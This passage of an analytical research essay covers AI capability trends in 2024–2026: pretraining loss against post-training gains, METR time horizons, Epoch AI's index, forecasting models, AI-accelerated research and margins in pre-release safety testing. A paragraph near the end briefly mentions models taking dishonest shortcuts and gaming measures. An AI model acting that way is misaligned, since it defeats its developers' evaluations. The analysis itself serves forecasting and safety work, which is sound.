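For more than two years after GPT-4, then, OpenAI's progress came mostly from outside pretraining. Better base models probably contributed more to Anthropic's progress than to OpenAI's, since according to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two loss curves but not their levels.

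### Unhobbling and new skills

None of this shows how much of the progress was unhobbling, because the base model's loss is the same whether post-training draws out existing ability or teaches new skills. In experiments on small models, post-training did both, but nobody has published the equivalent experiments for GPT-4o and o3.

Training compute gives weak evidence about whether reasoning training brought out abilities the base model already had or taught it new ones. By Ord's rough figures, reasoning training added about 1% to the compute used to train the first reasoning models, and o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o. Such a large gain from so little training suggests that most of the ability was already in the base model, and that reasoning training plus longer thinking brought it out. OpenAI then used about ten times as much reasoning training for o3 and gained another 6.5 points. That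 is perhaps a tenth of the pretraining compute, enough for a model to learn a good deal it didn't know before. The evidence gets weaker with each later model, as reasoning training approaches the scale of pretraining.

Gains from post-training may also be counted as pretraining gains, because a company can train its next base model on solutions that its reasoning models have written. Skills that began in post-training would then appear as a lower pretraining loss. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its recent training data comes from its own models, so outsiders can't tell how much this affects the fall in 2026.

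### The acceleration of 2024

Capabilities improved faster than before while OpenAI's loss was flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, going from roughly 8 points a year to 15. METR's time horizons grew about 40% faster from October 2024. Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

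The April date is five months before o1-preview. The gap may arise because a change of slope in noisy data is hard to date to the month, but reinforcement learning could also have helped before anyone released a reasoning model. In the LessWrong discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one reply points out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software for its time. This led people to suspect that Anthropic had used reinforcement learning on checkable tasks without teaching the model to think at length. Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet kept up well with o1 on such work.

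The same discussion raises the objection that two joined lines will nearly always fit past data better than one, because the analyst can choose where they bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) addresses this by testing predictions. It fits eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the data and checks how well each predicts the following six months, then adds the next observation and repeats the test. The curves range from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date.

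Epoch AI applied this to the ECI, to METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, and to two indices of its own, one built from mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. On all but the WeirdML index, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate is uncertain, but Epoch found that progress sped up whichever of four ways it used to prepare the data.

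A single straight line best predicted scores on WeirdML, where models have no tools and get only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. However, it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The three measures that did accelerate depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This is the pattern to expect if post-training caused the acceleration, because a better base model should have helped with WeirdML as well.

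A one-time gain would have produced only the jump. The steeper slope means reasoning models kept improving unusually fast after the first ones came out. This faster improvement could still be temporary, because developers started with very little reasoning training and had a lot of room to increase it.

Some analyses find a larger speedup in METR's measure than Epoch AI did. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's updated estimates, reports that the doubling time fell from 7 months to about 3.5 for models released since 2024. This means that horizons went from growing 3.3-fold a year to growing about tenfold. METR had suggested such a change in its original paper, but based on only six recent models. Epoch AI's estimate of a 40% speedup would shorten a seven-month doubling time only to five months. The two estimates use different cut-off dates and different models, and the gap between them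 gives a rough idea of how uncertain the size of the speedup is.

Errors in the human completion times probably don't explain the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, whose times would understate how long those tasks take. This could change the doubling time.

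Fithian found a flat range in METR's scale between 2 and 30 minutes, which models can cross without improving much. This may explain some of the speed-up in 2024, but it can't explain why growth stayed fast afterward. The best models had left the range by early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59 minutes, and horizons have kept doubling about every four months since then. The ECI, which doesn't use data on how long tasks take humans, sped up too.

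### One speed-up for each company

An industry-wide trend follows whichever company is ahead, which can hide changes at individual companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of LessWrong comments updated since 2024, gives the ECI trend separately for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, which put it in the lead. Anthropic's rate didn't change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025, and Anthropic took the lead. Each company sped up once, and the two speed-ups didn't compound. If they had, the frontier would now be moving four times as fast as it did before 2024.

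Most people attribute the first event to reasoning training and the second to coding agents that help Anthropic's researchers develop AI. Nobody proposed coding agents as the cause of the first, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist asks why the second event shouldn't have the same cause as the first, delayed until Anthropic began its own large-scale reasoning training.

METR had more access to Anthropic than any other outsider and judged that AI-assisted research was probably the main cause. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key to coordinating an AI slowdown*, reports that Anthropic limited what METR could examine and publish. METR had to omit from its public report Anthropic's own assessment of how much it was gaining from fundamental algorithmic breakthroughs rather than better training methods. That assessment would have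 helped readers judge between the explanations.

Independent evidence suggests that the agents help. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. He argues that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make an individual researcher there more than twice as productive. But a laboratory's progress also depends on how many experiments its chips can run, so doubling each researcher's productivity may not double the laboratory's rate of progress.

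OpenAI's researchers have coding agents too, so if agents had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should have sped up again at around the same time. According to Techkoll, METR sees no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or its own similar index, the MCI. That favours nostalgebraist's explanation only moderately, because Anthropic may use its agents more effectively, and OpenAI's pretraining loss did start to fall much faster in early 2026. Agents could have helped OpenAI improve its base models before the benchmarks showed any effect.

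The idea of a late arrival also has problems. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, more than half a year before its trend changed. That model scored 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had eight months earlier, a gain of 15 points a year, which is about the frontier's rate after OpenAI's speed-up. dprkay reads the newer trend in METR's chart of Anthropic's models as 29 points a year. If that is double the old rate, Anthropic had already been gaining 14 or 15 points a year and had little catching up to do. However, these figures come from Anthropic's index, and nostalgebraist finds that on the ordinary ECI, Anthropic's earlier slope was only a bit higher than OpenAI's before 2024.

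Base models are a third possible explanation. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and Anthropic's first Mythos model was larger than its predecessors. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 with a much lower loss than earlier ones and a much higher score than Claude Fable 5.2. Reasoning training could explain why Anthropic sped up in late 2025, but it can't explain why the base models then improved.

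### The steep fall in 2026

OpenAI may have put off the work that lowers loss. Machine Herald's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5, the First Fully Retrained Base Model Since GPT-4.5* (2026) describes GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 as products of further post-training. OpenAI's researchers could have kept finding better ways to pretrain during those years without using them in a released model. The improvements would then have appeared all at once in 2026. Mowshowitz dates the first lower loss to GPT-5.3, before the full retraining, which is possible if OpenAI continued pretraining an older base model.

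If the fall in loss reflects a backlog of base-model updates, its steepness is a poor guide to the underlying rate. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.23 in a little over four years, or roughly 0.05 a year. That is more than twice METR's earlier slope and a third of the later one. Anthropic's smoother curve supports the backlog explanation, since a company that kept updating its base models would have had less of a backlog. But Anthropic's loss also began to fall somewhat faster, so OpenAI's delay may not be the whole explanation.

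Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible with so little test data. An artefact confined to 2026 would not affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o3, because those models came out earlier and share a base model, but it would undermine the claim that pretraining has revived.

Even an accurate measurement of loss is hard to translate into ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor on loss among the problems that Pachocki acknowledges. No model can predict every token, because programmers make arbitrary choices, such as what to call a variable. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 on OpenAI's code removed nearly half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but about a quarter if it is 0.3.

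The fall also may not have required huge training runs. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said the company had trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, often far fewer. Better data could be part of the reason. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations and their tests were easy, so the same ratio may not hold for commercial models. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the fall came from using more compute.

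### Faster pretraining without a faster index

The revival of pretraining should have pushed up benchmark scores, so it's strange that the indices show no break in their trend. At the ratio of score gain to loss reduction seen between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add 56 points a year to a model's score, while the frontier was gaining about 15. That ratio clearly can't hold over such a large change, but even a much lower one would have visibly accelerated progress if everything else had continued as before.

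On 5 December 2026, three METR researchers proposed a possible explanation. According to Techkoll, they think models differ both in how well they predict text and in how effectively they use extra output tokens. A model can therefore do much better on benchmarks while its loss hardly changes. The ECI and MCI both let each model use whatever number of tokens works best for it, and the balance between the two abilities in OpenAI's models has changed over time.

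An index could rise by a steady 15 points a year even if the contribution from unhobbling halved. Before 2026, for example, better prediction might have supplied 1 of those points and better use of tokens 14, while in 2026 the split might have been 8 and 7. METR's researchers offer this only as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than METR's reports, and they haven't measured the two parts separately.

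Any of three more mundane explanations would weaken the inference that gains from outside pretraining have shrunk. New base models may need months of post-training before they reach their best performance. Part of the fall in loss may be specific to code like OpenAI's. An index built from benchmarks can also respond slowly when the best models get most of the questions right, although Epoch AI keeps adding harder ones.

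### A stalled base model as a test

OpenAI's flat stretch is the closest available case to a halt in base-model progress while work on everything else continues, which is where the predictions of the recurring and intermediate views differ. These are its scores on Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Release | ECI | Points a year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | |
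| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 18 |

The first two rows matter most for the recurring view. OpenAI gained more than 13 points in eleven months with hardly any help from pretraining, which was faster than the industry had progressed when base models were improving. Progress outside pretraining evidently doesn't need a new base model every year. But almost all of this gain came from scaling up one unhobbling, so it doesn't show that developers find another when gains from the first run low.

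The one-time view fits the third row better. Progress slowed after GPT-5 and recovered with a retrained base model, as expected if reasoning training had used up most of the gains available from the old one. The better base model might account for the whole recovery. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.5 have similar losses. GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than GPT-4o, scored 10 points higher, while GPT-5.5 scored less than 7 points higher than GPT-5.2. The slowdown may also be noise, since Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 a range of 149 to 157, and a score of 155 would mean there was no slowdown.

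Anyone looking only at the frontier would have missed it, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154 in November 2025 and kept the best score rising at its usual pace. The industry trend can stay steady even when the gains available to each company are uneven, because different companies can take the lead at different times.

If the intermediate view is right, a better base model should also make reasoning training more valuable. In Kaplan's comparison, a better base model added 10 points and o3's reasoning training added 22, so if the gains simply added up, both together would raise GPT-4o's score from 127 to 159. GPT-5.5, which had both, scored about 159 on Epoch AI's index, even with another year of post-training improvements. These scores therefore show no sign of an extra gain from the better base model. However, the two indices may not match exactly, and a difference of a few points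 would change the result.

A limit on loss like the one Pachocki proposes would provide a cleaner test, since companies could keep improving post-training while their base models stayed the same. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but they are unsure how much such progress depends on better pretraining. If capabilities kept rising at the old rate for several years under a limit, that would be strong evidence against both the one-time and the intermediate views.

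## Extrapolating trends when some gains may not repeat

Developers are unlikely to keep their base models fixed for years just to settle the question. Forecasters therefore have to extend past trends without knowing how much of the rise came from gains that can't repeat, but they can still work out how much the answer matters to their forecasts.

### A steady part and a sum of S-curves

A one-time gain usually arrives over months or years. It starts small, grows quickly while developers learn to use a new method, and then levels off. Using the S-shaped curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a time horizon h that grows partly through such gains is

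log₂ h(t) = c + gt + Σ Aᵢ σ((t − tᵢ)/wᵢ)

where c sets the starting level and g is the steady growth in doublings a year. Each one-time gain is worth Aᵢ doublings in total, is half complete at time tᵢ, and arrives more slowly the larger wᵢ is.

Suppose n such gains arrive each year, worth A doublings each on average. Over a long period, the total rises by about g + nA doublings a year. A straight line fitted to the data has that slope, regardless of how much of the growth comes from each term. Anyone who extends the line therefore assumes that gains of the same average size will keep arriving n times a year. If they stop, the earlier gains remain, but the horizon then grows by only g doublings a year.

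A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.71 doublings a year. If a one-time gain of two doublings is spread evenly over two years, growth rises to 2.71 doublings a year for those two years, or one every 4.4 months. The table extends both rates from the end of that period, starting at 16 hours, the longest horizon METR thought its older tasks could measure reliably.

| Years later | Fast slope continues | Old slope returns | Ratio |
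|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 hours | 52 hours | 2 |
| 2 | 690 hours | 172 hours | 4 |
| 3 | 4,500 hours | 565 hours | 8 |

After three years, task length exceeds two working years on the fast slope and reaches about 14 weeks on the old one. Ten doublings take 3.7 years on the fast slope and 5.8 on the old one.

The real figures are close to these. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days over its whole record and 131 days from 2023 on, or 1.86 and 2.79 doublings a year. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's earlier set, the doubling time from 2023 on was 165 days, and using 131 days instead changes a three-year forecast more than threefold.

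A one-time gain can appear gradually. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled thinking that a huge increase in reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours. The horizon's doubling time had instead shortened gradually, from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. A forecaster could not tell from that curve whether it showed a slow one-time gain or a lasting change of pace.

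More data only slowly helps distinguish the two forecasts. Six months after the one-time gain in the example ends, they differ by only 41%, while METR's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 spans a factor of twelve. Epoch AI judged its competing curves mainly by how well they predicted the next six months, which is a sensible test of whether progress has sped up but a weak test of whether the faster pace will last.

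The measuring scale can also produce an apparent one-time gain. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's time horizon at 4 minutes, in a range of METR's scale where longer tasks are barely harder. Moving from 4 minutes to the end of that range, at 30 minutes, adds 2.9 doublings but takes very little extra ability. Models can cross the range only once, so a trend line that includes the crossing overstates how fast horizons should grow afterwards.

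### A stock that refills

The sum of S-curves treats each gain's arrival as unrelated to base models. On the intermediate view, better base models expose new handicaps, which developers then remove. A simple equation for this is

dU/dt = rb − kU

where U is the stock of gains waiting for developers, b is the yearly rate of base-model progress, r is how much new stock each unit of that progress creates, and k is how fast developers work through the stock. Unhobbling adds kU a year. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured U, r or k.

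If b stays the same, the stock settles at rb/k and unhobbling adds rb a year. With base models improving by 10 index points a year and r at 0.5, that is 5 points a year whatever the value of k. But k determines how much is left if base models stall:

| Speed of removal (k) | Stock when base models stall | Gain in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 20 points | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.7 |

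Before the stall, a forecaster would see the same gain of 15 points a year in both cases. Afterwards, the developer that had been slow to remove handicaps could keep improving its models for years.

A small change extends the equation to the other two views. If every point of handicap removed exposes s new points, then

dU/dt = rb − (1 − s)kU

On the one-time view, r and s are both zero, so the stock only shrinks. On the intermediate view, s is zero but r is positive. On a strong version of the recurring view, s is 1, and unhobbling continues at the same pace even if base models never improve again. At s = 0.5, the gains run out once developers have gotten twice the stock they started with.

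The simplest version of the equation, with a constant k, fits OpenAI's history poorly. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed from GPT-4 until early 2026, so its gains from unhobbling should have faded, but they sped up in 2024. The equation can fit this if reasoning training suddenly raised k and let OpenAI work through a large backlog. That would also explain the slower progress after GPT-5 and the recovery with a retrained base model. However, the equation can fit almost any history if we choose when k jumps after seeing the data.

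John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described something like the refilling stock in Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Each new model catches up with people in some areas, and then its remaining weaknesses, such as poor judgement or failure to check its own work, limit what it can do. Schulman was answering the question of why the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036, and he said there might be more of these cycles than people expect. A long supply of handicaps can keep a trend going while also delaying AI that can do everything.

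### Separate curves for base models and reasoning

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a version of the S-curve model to METR's data in February 2026. They treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what the base model can do:

h(t) = c × B(t) × (1 + m × R(t))

Here B and R are S-curves for base models and reasoning, each rising from 0 to 1, and m sets how much reasoning can add. When fitted to 15 leading models released up to November 2025, the base-model curve reaches its midpoint on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then levels off.

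Ge and colleagues also proved a result about a fixed list of technologies whose effects multiply and which level off at evenly spaced times. In their proof, every technology is growing from the start, so total growth slows each time one levels off. The trend would therefore bend downwards from the first midpoint onward, rather than stay exponential and then stop suddenly. METR's trend bent upwards in 2024, so at least one large gain must have started late, as reasoning did.

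They present their model as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast. All the tests use the same data as the fit, and the model has more adjustable parameters than METR's line. They also fitted a single S-curve, with a midpoint in June 2025, by minimising squared errors in hours rather than in doublings, so the few models with the longest horizons dominate that fit.

By May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos had reached a horizon of 17.4 hours, far more than the single S-curve allows. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the midpoint. Even GPT-5, released two months after this curve's midpoint, had a horizon of only 2.3 hours, so the curve could hardly rise above 4.6 hours.

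The two-curve model's forecast was also too low, because it stayed close to METR's long-run trend until July. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, a seven-month doubling time gives about 5.6 hours by May, a third of what METR measured for Mythos. The predicted plateau is harder to check, because in the model reasoning can at most double the horizon after June 2026, and METR's original chart ended in May. Other evidence points against a plateau. The best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between mid-year and November, when Kinniment and colleagues reported that abilities useful for AI research were still improving rapidly.

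The numbers were wrong, but the idea behind them may still be right. Ge and colleagues argue that extending METR's trend line assumes another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and that the data can't show whether one will come. The same conclusion follows from treating progress as a sum of S-curves. If they made a mistake, it was to put the end of the reasoning gains too early.

### A constant threefold a year

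Others include unhobbling in the trend as a yearly rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts with training compute growing 4.5 times a year and better algorithms making it 3 times as effective each year. It then includes another factor of 3 for post-training, tools and scaffolds, based on an informal estimate from Anthropic. The paper puts the total at over 30 times a year.

Post-training supplies about 30% of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude. If post-training gains stopped, effective compute would still grow about 13-fold a year, but after four years it would be 1/81 of what the full trend implies. The paper notes that nearly all the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey date from 2022 and 2023, a short record from which to project a yearly rate.

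OpenAI's scores suggest that the real rate varied widely. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. If that gain was worth a tenfold increase in effective compute, the 21 points that OpenAI gained outside pretraining between GPT-4o and o3 would be worth more than a hundredfold increase in eleven months. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI was gaining about 6 points a year, the rate would have been only fourfold a year, close to Anthropic's estimate. The conversion is rough, but a forecaster who assumed threefold a year throughout would have greatly underestimated the gain between GPT-4o and o3, the largest unhobbling on record.

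### Forecasters who discounted the fast trend

In early 2026 the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* made a forecast based on the one-time view. Its author expected time horizons, which were doubling every 3.5 months, to grow more slowly in 2026 once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute, and to return to doubling every seven months in 2027. Two years at the fast pace would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, a level the old trend would have reached two years later. The post also gave a reason to take the fast trend seriously even if it was temporary. Developers had found a way to improve models quickly with a small part of their computing budget, so progress depended less on buying chips than people had thought, and developers might find another such method.

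The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, built a smaller discount into its forecasting model. The model estimates when AI companies will have an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using. The forecast depends on how fast horizons are growing now and on the horizon such a system would need. Matheus Popst, a reader, objected that the recent acceleration was temporary. He argued that companies were scaling up methods that are expensive to scale, but had started from very low levels. They could replace poor training text with expert-written data only once, and they had to pay for longer thinking each time someone used it.

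One of the model's creators replied that the forecast already allowed for this by assuming a doubling time of 5.5 months, slower than the recent trend. The forecast also didn't treat longer thinking as the main cause of progress, since no affordable amount of thinking would have let GPT-4o match GPT-5's horizon.

The group soon dropped most of the discount. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the doubling time to 4 months in Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 months in Eli Lifland's, because new models had stayed on the fast trend. Ten doublings take 4.6 years at 5.5 months each and 3.3 years at 4 months each. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of a separate judgement that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of three.

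By August the group no longer wanted to rely on horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether doublings get easier as horizons grow. The group added company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers as alternative measures. These track what the group is trying to forecast, though they don't separate one-time gains from recurring ones.

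Ajeya Cotra's forecast erred in the same direction. In January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a faster trend and guessed 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, Cotra called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By May, the early Mythos was close to the figure the long-run trend implied for the end of the year.

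So far, extending the fast slope has worked better than discounting it. This is weaker evidence for the recurring view than it may appear, because the cause of the fast progress seems to have changed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Popst may therefore have been right that the first acceleration was temporary. If so, the forecast of a slowdown failed because another gain arrived before that acceleration ended.

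A forecaster can include that possibility by giving new breakthroughs a yearly probability. Kokotajlo once suggested very roughly 8% a year for a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two. At that rate, the chance of at least one is 22% over three years and 57% over ten. This estimate covers only very large gains, so it is little help in predicting how many smaller fixes will be found. Kokotajlo later changed his dates because of faster ordinary progress and METR's findings about AI-assisted research, with no visible use of this estimate.

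### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

Patel, who had argued a year earlier that new bottlenecks would keep appearing, now expects much faster progress. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) shortens the estimate for superintelligence from most of a decade or more to 2030 at the latest. Patel thinks AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers might be a couple of years away, or only months. He cites METR's assessment of Anthropic and the company's statement that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work by August, up from under 1% in February.

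Much of the argument relies on progress in mathematics, where AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. Sceptics reply that proving theorems is different from asking good questions. Patel accepts the distinction but thinks it matters less in AI research, where companies mostly want methods that measurably work. Persistence and wide knowledge may be enough to find many such methods. Researchers could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, about two years earlier, because most of its components already existed.

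This is consistent with Patel's earlier view about bottlenecks. Models can still lack several things that people have, as long as AI researchers can supply them quickly. The forecast depends more on how fast researchers find what is missing than on how much is missing.

Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind doubts that speed. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI systems will outperform every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether better AI researchers could produce many orders of magnitude of progress from a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is still too weak. Kokotajlo expects limitations such as models' need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research.

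The results of 2026 fit both forecasts. Kokotajlo would expect a doubling of Anthropic's pace at the start of an intelligence explosion, but the same doubling could also occur in the middle of one more large S-curve. Erdil's predictions for 2027 include AI that can beat any video game on Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If both come true, developers will have removed some well-known handicaps on schedule, without the intelligence explosion that Kokotajlo expects.

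### When AI systems look for the fixes

If AI does more of the search, developers could use up a limited supply of gains sooner or create new ones sooner. In the refilling-stock model, the first would mean a higher k and the second a higher b.

The slow developer in the table has a stock of 20 points and a k of 0.25. If AI doubles k, yearly gains from unhobbling jump from 5 points to 10, fall to about 7 after two years, and eventually return to 5. The stock shrinks to 10 points, so the developer gains 10 extra points in total. If AI instead doubles b, the rate of base-model progress, gains from unhobbling climb gradually from 5 points a year towards 10, and stay near 10 as long as base models keep improving at that pace. After about two years, unhobbling adds roughly 7 points a year in both cases, but the gains are shrinking if AI doubled k and growing if it doubled b.

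*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much help researchers would need to double overall progress. Suppose software normally supplies half the growth in effective compute and extra chips supply the rest. To double that growth without buying chips any faster, software has to improve three times as fast. If research output depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, tripling it with labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times for the start of the acceleration.

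Keeping up that pace requires more and more help from AI, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and the human workforce can't grow faster to make up for it. Cotra's guess for the present is about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. The same diminishing returns apply to any search for unhobblings. If an AI made researchers ten times faster and then stopped improving, a developer would find a burst of fixes and then slow towards its old pace.

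There are reasons to doubt the larger figures. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubted that help from AI explained the first Mythos model's progress in the spring. Anthropic's researchers had estimated a fourfold productivity gain from it, but METR had earlier found that software engineers greatly overestimate such gains.

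Todd also describes a survey of 18 researchers at Anthropic. One thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Nobody had said the same of Claude Opus 4.6. Those four evidently believed that the new model had useful abilities that its scaffold didn't yet bring out, as the intermediate view predicts. However, Anthropic suspected that further discussion would lower the numbers.

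AI can search most easily where a computer can score the results. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research offers plenty of such scores, including loss on unseen text and the time a model takes to master an unfamiliar game. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, thinks that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that models can't game. Patel replies that methods developed for narrow tests often help with many other tasks. For example, researchers first built the transformer for translation and tested early reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs.

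Wu's point seems stronger for handicaps than for base models. Base models have a ready-made score, pretraining loss, which improves slowly and is fairly hard to fake during normal research. Many remaining handicaps, such as poor judgement or dishonest shortcuts, have no comparable score. If that is right, AI will first speed up base-model progress and the easily tested fixes, and the untested handicaps will make up a growing share of what is left to improve.

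Outsiders can't yet check which part of the work AI has sped up most. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, which is some evidence that the gains are not about to run out.

### Margins in safety tests

Companies test models for dangerous abilities before release, but a better prompt, scaffold or round of fine-tuning may later draw out more than the tests found. Once a model is released with its pretraining fixed, its base model no longer improves, so in the simplest refilling-stock model it can gain at most the stock it had on release day. That is 5 points for one developer in the table and 20 for the other. Testers should add that margin to their results once for each new base model.

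If removing handicaps exposes new ones, the margin has to be larger. It doubles at s = 0.5, and at s = 1 no fixed margin is enough, because the model could keep improving for as long as people use it. The developer would then have to retest the model regularly and be able to withdraw it. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it would need to allow for every later improvement before publishing them.

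Early safety frameworks dealt with this mainly through retesting. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. Six months of gains amounts to a factor of 1.7 at Anthropic's informal rate of threefold a year, but would amount to about 14 at the pace implied by OpenAI's move from GPT-4o to o3. A calendar rule therefore protects reasonably well when gains arrive steadily, but much less well when a large gain arrives at once.

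Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, also has a threshold for the speed of progress. According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in November that it might be about to meet the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

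That threshold measures how fast new models are improving, so it doesn't provide a margin for a model that has already passed its tests. A one-time burst of progress could also cross it. If AI helped Anthropic clear a backlog of fixes in a year, the pace of progress might double and then fall back. Acting on the burst would still make sense, because the more capable models would already be in use by the time the slowdown was visible.
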